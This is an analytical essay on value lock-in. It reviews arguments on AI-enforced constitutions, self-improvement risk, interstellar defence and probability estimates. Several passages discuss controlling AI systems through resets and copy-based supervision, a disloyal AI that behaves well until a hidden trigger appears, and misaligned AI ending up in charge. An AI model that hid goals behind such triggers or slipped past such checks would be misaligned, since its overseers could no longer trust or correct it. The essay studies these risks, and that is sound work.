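Intact data is also useless if nobody can read it. *A tape I cannot read* describes how, in December 2025, a specialist from the Computer History Museum recovered Unix V4, an operating system from 1973, from a forgotten tape. He needed special equipment to read the magnetic signal. Finnveden's scheme avoids this problem only because it assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and moves the data to new hardware, so it wouldn't work for a sealed vault.

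### Applying stored values to new cases

Stored values have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Relying on AI to do so raises the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. They argue that AI systems with human-level ability would be enough, and that an institution that already dominated the world could ban competing AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods.

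The systems' values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, either. Suppose, very roughly, that handing over to AI preserved 80 per cent of what the founders cared about, and that handing over to each human generation preserved 95 per cent. If nothing lost ever came back, the human route would be worse after five generations. (If alignment fails, ordinary human politics probably won't continue. The three researchers think misaligned AI systems would more likely end up in charge.)

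MacAskill gives a concrete version of the scheme in his Forethought essay. A dominant power trains an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It builds its military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that the current systems still have the same goals. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant. Two countries could also use such a system to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's robots were loyal to it.

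Suppose the constitution gives every adult one vote, and a man makes ten thousand digital copies of himself before an election. The text doesn't settle how many votes he has, but the institution could start up the stored AGI, explain the situation and ask. The AGI's goals would have had no time to drift, but it would have to learn what a digital copy is, and its answer may depend on how somebody explains that.

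Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose consulting many copies of the judge, giving them the evidence in different orders, and comparing their answers. If the order changes the verdict, something has gone wrong. Another warning sign would be if a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of the verdict and was sure that the verdict broke a rule that should never be broken. The institution would use similar checks on the systems that do its everyday work, resetting them often and having less-exposed copies supervise them.

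Tests can't cover every situation. For example, a disloyal system might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number, which the testers can't calculate. The three researchers suggest supervising a system more closely whenever it receives an input that nobody could have tested, and developing tools to read its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could develop them, but they are very uncertain.

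These checks would also block changes we might want. Madison owned slaves all his life. A court that could always consult him might well have treated the abolition of slavery as a departure from the founders' values, which in part it was. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes caused by moral reflection as well as those caused by accident. They add that repeatedly resetting and testing minds could be a serious wrong if the minds had moral standing.

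They consider the case for storage solid and the case for faithful execution somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. The lack of a known objection is weak evidence, since nobody has ever run an institution of this kind.

### Goals with no single location

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, thinks preserving goals may be feasible if AGI is a single agent with an explicit utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. But in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he points out that AGI might instead be a society of interacting parts, with no formula governing all of them. Economies, ecosystems and, to some extent, brains already work this way. The goals of such a society would emerge from the balance between its parts and change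 whenever that balance changed.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes organisms in similar terms. Evolution has built the guiding value of fitness into countless mechanisms throughout the body, and no separate part of an organism contains its values.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to write the values down, but copying them may not require finding them. An exact copy of a person's brain would have that person's values, wherever in the brain they were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend storing entire minds, so their argument doesn't depend on a separate file of values. They can't rule out that such a mind will drift as it learns, which is why they rely so heavily on resets.

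The reply is less convincing for a whole society. In principle, somebody could store every mind in it, but restoring the society to its earlier state would mean resetting everyone at once. Tomasik considers a world government that forces all its members to share the same values. Totalitarian states have tried something similar with moderate but short-lived success, and he thinks it might work better among digital minds, because the government could edit out rebellious impulses. His objection still applies to a society without such a government.

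Editing goals can also make values less stable. Tomasik suggests that human values have partly held steady because human brains are alike and evolve slowly. Engineers could change a digital mind's goals far more quickly, so AGI might speed up value drift unless somebody works hard to preserve those goals.

He is probably right about that, but the same tools would let an institution reverse any change it noticed. Whether drift speeds up or stops may therefore depend on whether those in charge want to stop it. *Institutional AI* (2026) restates a standard argument that they will, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would lose more from this than from almost any other misfortune, because it would then destroy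 the books it had collected.

This gives the agent a motive to keep its goals, but not the ability. Some goals also include a willingness to reconsider, and a system under pressure from competitors might accept some drift in its goals in exchange for faster improvement.

Even if a civilisation eventually fixes its goals, Tomasik expects them to drift a lot first, possibly enough to seem almost alien to people today. The effects of today's campaigns for particular values would then disappear before lock-in, unless the technology for fixing goals arrives within decades.

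### Small risks over a billion changes

An AI system that improves itself will go through many versions. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that a system making a billion changes to itself is effectively certain to fail unless it proves each one correct, because every change carries a separate risk. This is a constant hazard, counted per change instead of per year. If the risk is one in a million per change, a billion changes would lead to a thousand failures on average. For a 99 per cent chance of no failures, the risk per change would have to be one in a hundred billion.

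Yudkowsky proposes using proof to keep a system's goals fixed, but Tomasik doubts that this is possible. Currently, the most plausible route to AGI is through learned systems that people often can't interpret. A system would also have to verify a successor more intelligent than itself.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on catching failures rather than on proof. Suppose nine unmodified copies of the original system examine every proposed change, and a change goes ahead only if at least five approve. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of approving a bad change, about one bad change in 80 million gets through. If each proposed change also has a one in a million chance of being bad, the chance that any bad change gets through in a billion proposals is about one in 80,000.

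But copies of one mind are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because a misleading argument can deceive all of them. If one bad change in a thousand could fool all nine copies, the system would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through its billion changes, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Redundancy works much better for storage, because radiation strikes different computers at random. The institution could use several different designs to check each other, as long as they agreed on what the goals were.

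It could also make fewer changes. If it stopped improving its systems after a million changes, the total risk from self-improvement would stop growing. The risk per change could then be as high as one in a hundred million, a thousand times higher than before, and still leave a 99 per cent chance of avoiding failure.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes several other ways values could last. One is that the people who hold them keep living, either because medicine has stopped ageing or because they have become digital. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime could persist indefinitely.

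The economist Robin Hanson doubts that living longer would keep values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, and their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, yet people keep changing what it does, and it stops working as the systems around it change. Individuals also change their values during their lives.

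He is right that immortality isn't enough to keep goals fixed. But firms and cities last by replacing their members, and the newcomers gradually replace the founders' values with their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose repeatedly restoring AI systems to an exact copy of their original state, which nobody does with a firm. His point about software is harder to answer, since an unchanged program can fail in a changed world, and unchanged values might similarly stop being a sensible guide to action.

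Copies of Stalin may also come into conflict with one another, a problem MacAskill doesn't mention. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy might pursue its own happiness. The copies would agree that Stalin should rule but disagree about which one. An AI designed to care about the regime and not about itself would be a safer choice.

Rulers could also design the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the order they were born into. Even without a dictator, if each society designed its children to hold the moral views of the day, it would lose the chance for moral change that each new generation now brings.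 MacAskill compares this generational change to the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them.

Designed children still have to grow up and learn, so their goals could drift like any other mind's. A small error in one generation's design could also pass to the next, unless the designers returned to the original specification each time. Security would again depend mostly on an accurate stored original and people willing to use it.

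People might also edit themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain that his faith is true, or a party member who proves her loyalty by giving herself a preference for the party that nothing can remove. The usual rule for revising beliefs shows why certainty would be so durable:

P(belief given evidence) = P(evidence given belief) × P(belief) / P(evidence).

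If P(belief) is 1, then P(evidence) equals P(evidence given belief), so the two cancel out and P(belief given evidence) is also 1. So no evidence the believer considers possible can change his mind.

A fixed belief can still leave much about a person's behavior undetermined. Two people who are equally certain of a scripture may disagree about what it requires. MacAskill also considers someone who adopts a preference to obey a religious teacher and to keep that preference. The follower will want to go on obeying, but what they do will change whenever the teacher's instructions do.

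### Reasoning that exploits a flaw

In a comment on the Forethought report, the computer engineer Wei Dai described a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much pleasure as possible. It fills the universe with hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. One of its AI systems then finds an argument that a new design of hedonium would be twice as efficient. The system is convinced only because its reasoning has a flaw, and the new design is optimised for something other than pleasure. All the other systems share the flaw, so they accept the argument too.

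A civilisation could store its values perfectly and stay loyal to them, but still end up pursuing something else because of faulty reasoning. Checking against the original system may not help, because it may well make the same mistake. Locking in one design of hedonium wouldn't be safe either. The design might be flawed from the start, and the systems could still accept a bad argument about how best to produce it.

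Finnveden broadly agrees that a civilisation which wants to keep thinking can't be sure its thinking will go well. But it could repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. He guesses that competent civilisations aiming for the right answer would probably find it if one exists, though he is more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their existing views.

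A civilisation could instead try to block dangerous reasoning. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could design a reliable filter, since it would have to recognise arguments that exploit flaws nobody has noticed. Finnveden replied that the filter could be unreasonably conservative, so that most systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea.

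Wei Dai then asked whether philosophy and technology can be separated like this. For instance, engineers who want to replace a stored mind with a more efficient version need a view on whether the new version is the same mind. He also thought that how much value lock-in would sacrifice mattered more than whether it was feasible. If the only way to lock in a goal loses 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, few people who cared about the goal would choose to lock it in.

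Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might eventually reach similar conclusions, wherever they started. If so, institutions could lock in many different values only by refusing to think about some questions.

### Whether a rigid system could survive

A system that avoids new ideas may be unable to cope with new problems. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the apparent inconsistency of human values is an advantage, because it lets people seize opportunities and escape dangers that no intelligence could have predicted. An agent that pursued only one goal, such as making paperclips, would be confined to a very small niche.

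This objection to fixed goals seems too strong. A keeper whose only aim is to keep a lighthouse lit can switch from oil to electricity without changing his goal, and he has good reason to care about storms, thieves and his own health. But he has to learn to recognise new dangers, and learning is also the main way a mind's values might drift. A system can reduce the risk of drift by learning less, but it then depends more on the world staying much the same.

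The natural environment on Earth may stay stable enough for goals to be kept fixed for a long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe this century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better, because diseases wouldn't infect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole planet mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years, and machines could survive that on nuclear power or stored energy.

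The three researchers are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it gave up all economic growth and new technology. That would be long enough to count as value lock-in. Their confidence seems reasonable about natural disasters but is harder to justify about problems the civilisation might create for itself, such as a fault shared by all its machines.

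Complete stagnation can't last for trillions of years, because the Sun will consume the Earth in seven or eight billion. To outlive the planet, a civilisation would have to develop space travel before it stopped changing, and then survive physical events that nobody can yet predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent, but they reached that figure by judgement, not calculation.

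## Strategic analysis: whether power can be kept, and how likely lock-in is

Fixed goals shape the far future only if the people or machines that hold them also keep power. The Nazis sometimes called their state the Thousand-Year Reich, but it lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it in war. A perfect record of its leaders' goals would not have prevented that defeat.

In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list foreign intervention among the main causes of past instability. They include influence without invasion, citing Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

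MacAskill's Forethought essay describes several ways outsiders might stop being a threat. One power might dominate the world, or rivals might bind themselves by treaty. Defence might also become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anybody, most plausibly once people have settled other star systems. He adds that inventions will stop upsetting the balance of power when there is little left to invent.

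### One dominant power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that has no military or economic rival and can build as many loyal AI systems as it likes. Past rulers needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, who could refuse to work. Loyal AI systems could do all of those jobs, so a general strike would achieve nothing. Opponents would have to actively harm the institution, and it could watch for that.

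The watching would be expensive at first. The three researchers estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, a full-time watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's total output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $19 trillion a year after twenty years, and the world might be much richer by then.

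They think far less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy or match it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't control. They are most uncertain about hacking, since a very centralised world might have weaknesses that a decentralised one lacks. Those doing the surveillance might also fail to understand AI systems much more capable than themselves, so the institution would have to keep the best AI for itself or ban any AI better than its own.

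All of this assumes the institution is already dominant. MacAskill expects AI to speed up technological progress so much that a small lead could become decisive. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky suggests that a head start of a few months could turn into a technological lead of several centuries. But rivals can anticipate this. Tomasik points out that weaker states often band together against a country that looks likely to dominate them, though sometimes they join it instead. The case that a dominant power could stay dominant is therefore stronger than the case that one will emerge.

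### Treaties between rivals

Rivals may fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the rivals could jointly design AI systems committed to a compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. As with the AI-enforced treaty described earlier, each side would need to be able to inspect the other's robots.

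Two powers might use such a treaty to divide up the galaxy. It would be better for them to sign it before any settlers leave, so that the enforcing systems can travel with them. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations at different stars, notes that almost nothing except a physical visit could verify a distant civilisation's claims.

*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) concludes from precedents on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. Those precedents come from governments that could cheat or withdraw, so they are weaker evidence about treaties that machines would enforce. But governments would first have to agree to build the machines, and that agreement would be an ordinary treaty.

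### Attack and defence on Earth

A situation is defence-dominant if holding territory is much easier than taking it. MacAskill counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence, even though they only destroy things, because a powerful country won't invade a weak one that might use them. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

AI may favour attackers. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), many viruses still have no cure, and essential services often run on software that nobody has updated for years. A defender has to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. The paper also cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield.

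These are examples of destruction, not conquest, and a country that can black out its rival's cities can't necessarily govern them. A regime that hopes to last a million years still has to survive every attack, including attacks by people who don't want its territory. When both sides are vulnerable, both have a reason to keep the peace, but if this deterrence failed on average once in 10,000 years, it would fail about a hundred times in that period.

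### Holding a star system

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be easy to defend, though he isn't confident. In a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he notes that an attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, probably in full view. The defender could keep moving its resources unpredictably, or surround itself with dust, since even a speck does enormous damage to a ship travelling near the speed of light. The defender could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

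In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *War in space*, Rob Wiblin retells AI researcher Beren Millidge's more detailed analysis of a hypothetical war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Their civilisations have settled every star and have nothing useful left to invent.

The attackers could combine the power of all their stars into a laser of about 10^35 watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, so the laser could do it without warning in roughly a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't fit his own figures.) But the attackers would see their target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a planet, because its orbit is predictable, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random.

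Attackers could instead launch projectiles that travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light and could steer towards a moving target. A projectile would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so defenders who saw the launch would have plenty of time to prepare. A small push sideways would make the projectile miss, so they wouldn't have to destroy it.

An invasion fleet must carry fuel to slow down when it arrives, and as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, the attackers also have to accelerate that fuel at the start. If stopping one tonne of cargo takes nine tonnes of fuel, they have to launch ten tonnes. The exhaust would also show the defenders exactly where the fleet was. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

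This supports the claim that galaxies are hard to conquer well, but MacAskill's claim about star systems much less. Neighbouring stars may be only about four light years apart. The same projectile would cover that distance and arrive about five months after the light from its launch, or two weeks after if it travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Someone aiming a laser would have to predict the target's position only eight years ahead, instead of five million. A new settlement might also have few defences. Wiblin stresses that the defender's advantage applies to a mature civilisation that has spread out and prepared, and that humanity, on a single planet, is now about as vulnerable as it could be.

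If the first owners of star systems keep them, a great deal depends on how people first share them out. MacAskill notes that finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction whoever was richest. The sharing out could happen soon after AI transforms industry. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies.

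Defence-dominance would secure ownership of the stars, but it wouldn't by itself keep the owners' values fixed. As MacAskill acknowledges, ideas can spread without any territory changing hands. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that each expedition could carry the same stable values and an agreed procedure for settling any differences that had developed by the time two groups met again.

### An end to disruptive inventions

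New technologies have often changed who holds power and what people believe. When people took up farming, they lived in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, meaning it has made every major invention, no new weapon or means of communication could upset the existing order.

A regime would find it hard to know that it had reached this point. Even if its scientists had found nothing important for a thousand years, they might have been looking in the wrong places. A dominant power could ban research instead, but then its safety would depend on catching everyone who broke the ban.

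To reach maturity, a regime would also have to survive the period when most of the inventions arrived. MacAskill expects AI to compress much of this invention into years or decades. That period could be more dangerous for those in power than any in history, even if what followed was very stable.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't have to be secure for ever from the start. Like the dictator in the earlier example, the leaders of a world government might use ten secure years to obtain the next twenty, and those twenty to obtain the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people will live indefinitely once medicine extends life expectancy faster than they age.

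Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think lock-in could be gradual. The rulers could spread out the cost, develop the technology as they went along, and decide later exactly what to lock in. They might not want permanence at first.

Suppose that a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, and that each period is twice as long as the one before. After n periods it has lasted

10 × (2^n − 1) years.

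It passes a billion years in the 27th period, and its chance of surviving all 27 is 0.9^27, or about 6 per cent. If it instead had a 10 per cent chance of falling in every decade, its chance of surviving the 100 million decades in a billion years would be practically zero.

| Chance of falling in each period | Chance of lasting a million years (17 periods) | Chance of lasting a billion years (27 periods) |
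|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 84 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 130 million |

Most of the failures come early. With a 10 per cent risk, about a third of regimes would fall in the first 150 years, while getting from a million years to a billion takes only ten more periods. But none of the regimes in the table would last for ever, because with a constant risk per period the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. Some would last for ever only if the risk per period also fell. If it halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and so on, about 81 per cent of the regimes would be permanent.

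The calculation shows how much the doubling would achieve if it continued, but it doesn't show that any regime could sustain it. After ten periods, or about 10,000 years, the rulers would have to secure the next 10,000 years at no greater risk. MacAskill's argument is most plausible if they soon acquire one technology that provides most of the later doublings at once, such as AGI that reliably enforces their rules.

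Keeping power for even the first ten years may be harder than it sounds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote Hanson's suggestion that a typical digital mind might experience a thousand years for each calendar year. Ten calendar years would then contain 10,000 years of politics. They see this mainly as a reason for stability to be established early by human leaders, who would otherwise face many wars and upheavals within their own lifetimes, but fitting so much politics into ten years would also make stability harder to achieve.

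MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests the American founders might turn out to have done so. Their liberal values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years, and the United States might win the race to superintelligence and build those values into institutions that AI enforces. This is possible, but the founders' success would then have depended on many later events that could easily have gone differently.

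### Influence through ownership

The distribution of influence might also become fixed without anybody taking over. In his 2014 post *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts with a simple model in which whoever controls resources also controls whatever those resources produce. If everybody reinvested everything, each person's share of the world would stay the same.

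People who spend more would gradually lose their share of wealth to more patient investors. If patient investors started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 5 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 4 per cent, they would own half after about 480 years. Eventually they would own nearly all of it, and the shares would stop changing.

Christiano knows that the real economy doesn't work like this. He thinks the main reason is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can control what the next generation will want. But if machines did nearly all the work, the owners could make the machines serve the owners' values. The distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI arrived might then last for a very long time. Christiano calls this a "crystallization of influence" and considers it plausible but far from certain.

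Tomasik replies that investors don't all get the same returns, since some will buy the next Google and others a company that fails. Christiano answers that he claimed only that shares would stay constant in expectation. If a fund starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and its share is equally likely to rise or fall by half each decade, its expected share after a century is still 1 per cent. But its typical share is only about 0.24 per cent, because one rise and one fall together leave it with three-quarters of what it had.

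Redistribution is a harder problem for the model. Christiano accepts that if a private fund collected 1 per cent of the world's income today, governments would probably tax or confiscate much of it. He thinks this might change if machines gained political representation and 1 per cent of them shared the fund's values. Tomasik doubts it, because coalitions take wealth from others whenever they have the power to. Christiano agrees that if 10 per cent of people held some set of values, everyone else might unite to stamp out those values.

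The model also assumes that property rights survive. Tomasik notes that almost every political system that once seemed secure has ended, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Christiano argued that if a disaster destroyed half of all owners at random, each owner's expected share would stay the same. But wars don't strike at random, and Germany's losses in the Second World War resulted partly from its government's values.

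Tomasik's objections are convincing against the claim that the distribution of influence will stop changing. They are weaker against the claim that a larger share of influence now means a larger expected share later, which he accepts as long as the competing values stay fixed. The second claim would be enough to give people a reason to promote good values today, even though nobody could predict which values would win. If the values also change, this reason largely disappears.

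### Competition and alien civilisations

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that taking over the world requires much more than immortality. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with one another all the time. Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could produce a permanent takeover, the one in which a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. He doubts this will happen.

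Hanson objects to the account of how a power would become dominant, not to the claim that it could stay dominant. MacAskill's later essay also relies less on a single system. A country might turn a small lead into a decisive one, or defence might become so strong that the existing powers all kept what they had. But Hanson is right that MacAskill's argument needs one of these things to happen, and immortality alone won't bring it about.

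If competition continues, it can change a society's values even when no individual's values change, because individuals whose values help them gain resources will become more common. Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology. He thinks its long-run result might be predictable, with most of the galaxy belonging to beings that do little except strive for resources.

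Selection would lock in a future like that without anyone choosing it. Spreading other values now would be useless if they were going to lose anyway, but limiting competition before the result was settled might still be worthwhile. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that selection might weaken if AI systems were equally good at gaining resources whatever their final goals. A system that wanted to build temples could then compete as well as one that wanted to fill the galaxy with copies of itself.

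Ending competition might not keep values stable either. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values came from strong competition and that freedom from competitive pressure causes values to drift. On this view, a power with no rivals would lose one of the things that had kept its values stable. It would have to rely on engineering instead, such as regularly restoring its AI systems to their original state.

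Hanson also criticises MacAskill's remedy, which is to have institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity thinks carefully about its values. Hanson argues that institutions with that much power could cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. This is a good reason to be careful about how much power they get, though leaving competition alone could also end in lock-in, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

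Hanson's last objection is that nothing can be locked in for ever, because even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. He may be right, but the definition of value lock-in requires only millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect first contact to be billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common.

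The outcome of meeting aliens would depend on the balance between attack and defence. If conquest was easy, the aliens might end the lock-in. If it was hard, they would limit how far human-originating civilisation could spread, but wouldn't necessarily change its values. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe should put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all the galaxies still within reach would then never meet a new rival.

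### Opinions about how likely lock-in is

Nobody has measured the probability of lock-in, so all the estimates are personal judgements. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (how spread out the possible outcomes are) will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of the fall will come from causes other than human extinction and AI takeover.

Suppose that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, so that the variance is 2,500. MacAskill's estimate would be correct if this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would also be correct if the century was certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other. In that second case a lot would be at stake, but few people would say that the outcome had been locked in. His figure is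 therefore compatible with a one in three chance of lock-in but does not imply it.

MacAskill also thinks human extinction is less of a special case than people assume, because another civilisation might take our place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our region of space. If both chances were 50 per cent, there would be a 25 per cent chance that the region stayed empty. Much of the argument for preventing extinction would then also depend on judgements about which civilisation would be better.

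Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not estimate how likely lock-in is to happen. The figure of at least 20 per cent reported earlier is the probability that a society stable for a trillion years is possible. They think it unlikely that the future will remain unpredictable at every stage, and they expect some people to want stability. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and gave monuments names promising that they would last for ever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments. The researchers suspect that he would have prevented this if he could. They think the main obstacle to lock-in would be getting different groups to agree, not the cost.

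Karnofsky says he is far from confident about lock-in. He describes three possible futures: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition has predictable results, or real change continues. He argues that if this century determines which one happens, it is extraordinarily important, even if the outcome is continued change. This seems right, but only if the outcome lasts. If a free and changing society could still become locked in a thousand years later, this century would have settled much less.

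Tomasik doubts that present human values will last. He says it would be very surprising if, out of all the life that has existed over billions of years, people in the twenty-first century happened to be the ones whose values survived. He compares people who extrapolate from recent moral progress to a small mammal 50 million years ago that noticed its ancestors' tails getting longer and assumed the trend would continue forever.

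This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but specific evidence can raise it. If lock-in requires AGI, generations that lived long before AGI could not have locked in their values, and the generation that builds it isn't a random draw from history. Later generations still could, though, and so could the machines. Tomasik's doubt is also mainly about whose values will last. He accepts that some set of values may eventually be locked in, though probably not soon.

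### When AGI might arrive

In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, that put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. In July 2026, the forecast dates on Metaculus were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version.

The 2025 forecasts gave a 23 per cent chance that AGI would arrive after 2045 or never. Any such date also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Requiring AI to outperform almost every professional in every kind of desk work would give a later date than requiring it only to match an average worker in most jobs.

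None of these is a forecast of lock-in, which would also require someone to want it, develop the technology and hold on to power. If AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving this century, it would need about a 37 per cent chance of then leading to complete lock-in by 2100 for the overall chance to be one in three. If that 37 per cent were 5 per cent instead, the overall chance would be about 4.5 per cent. Disagreement about what people will do with AGI can therefore matter more than disagreement about whether it arrives in 2032 or 2045.

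Some people think industry in space could also decide who holds power. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that whoever first starts surrounding the Sun with solar collectors might gain a decisive advantage, and guesses that this is 10 to 35 years away. That is only one person's guess, but it shows how the important date might not be when AGI arrives.

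### Whether lock-in must eventually happen

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, while one that favours it may need only a few years to make it permanent.

If lock-in had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of happening within 1,000 years and more than a 99.99 per cent chance within 10,000. But the annual chance might not stay constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, lock-in would have only about a 13 per cent chance of ever happening.

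The three researchers reply that if stable states that are now fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, something would have to be keeping society out of them, so at least some stabilisation would already have happened. For instance, a constitution that reliably prevented anyone from seizing permanent power would itself be locked in. This is a strong argument that some feature of society will eventually become stable if civilisation lasts long enough. But that feature might be a minimal rule that leaves nearly everything else open, and it might be one that every possible history would have reached anyway.

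The argument also depends on the stable states being very hard to leave. Suppose each locked-in regime lasts ten million years on average, followed by a thousand years of freedom before the next. Civilisation would spend 99.99 per cent of its time locked in, but after a billion years it would have passed through about a hundred regimes, and the choice of the first might no longer matter.

Even if lock-in is certain, people today have much less reason to work on it if it is far away. Suppose again that lock-in has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, so that the average wait is 1,000 years, and that a present campaign's influence halves every ten years. On average, only about 1.4 per cent of that influence would be left when lock-in came. Nearly all of that average comes from the roughly 5 per cent chance that lock-in happens within the next fifty years.

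## Experiments and observations on present AI systems

Most arguments about AI and lock-in concern machines that nobody has built yet, but researchers have begun to test two related questions on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The questions are whether using chatbots narrows the range of people's views and whether an AI agent keeps to a goal it has been given.

### A loop between people and chatbots

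*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way that a society's beliefs could get stuck without anybody intending it. Developers train a model on what people write, so it picks up their beliefs. People then consult the model and hear those beliefs repeated. They become more confident in them because they treat the model as an independent source, although some of what it tells them came from people like themselves. Their later writing helps to train the next model.

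In the formal version, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new measurement, which contains some random error, and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the users' estimates in turn. Trust is also a number. A trust of 0.1 means treating somebody's estimate as if it rested on only a tenth of the evidence claimed for it. The group never settles on the right answer if

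number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in both directions is enough. The product on the left is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. If it is above 1, confidence that comes only from repetition grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The earliest measurements then far outweigh later ones.

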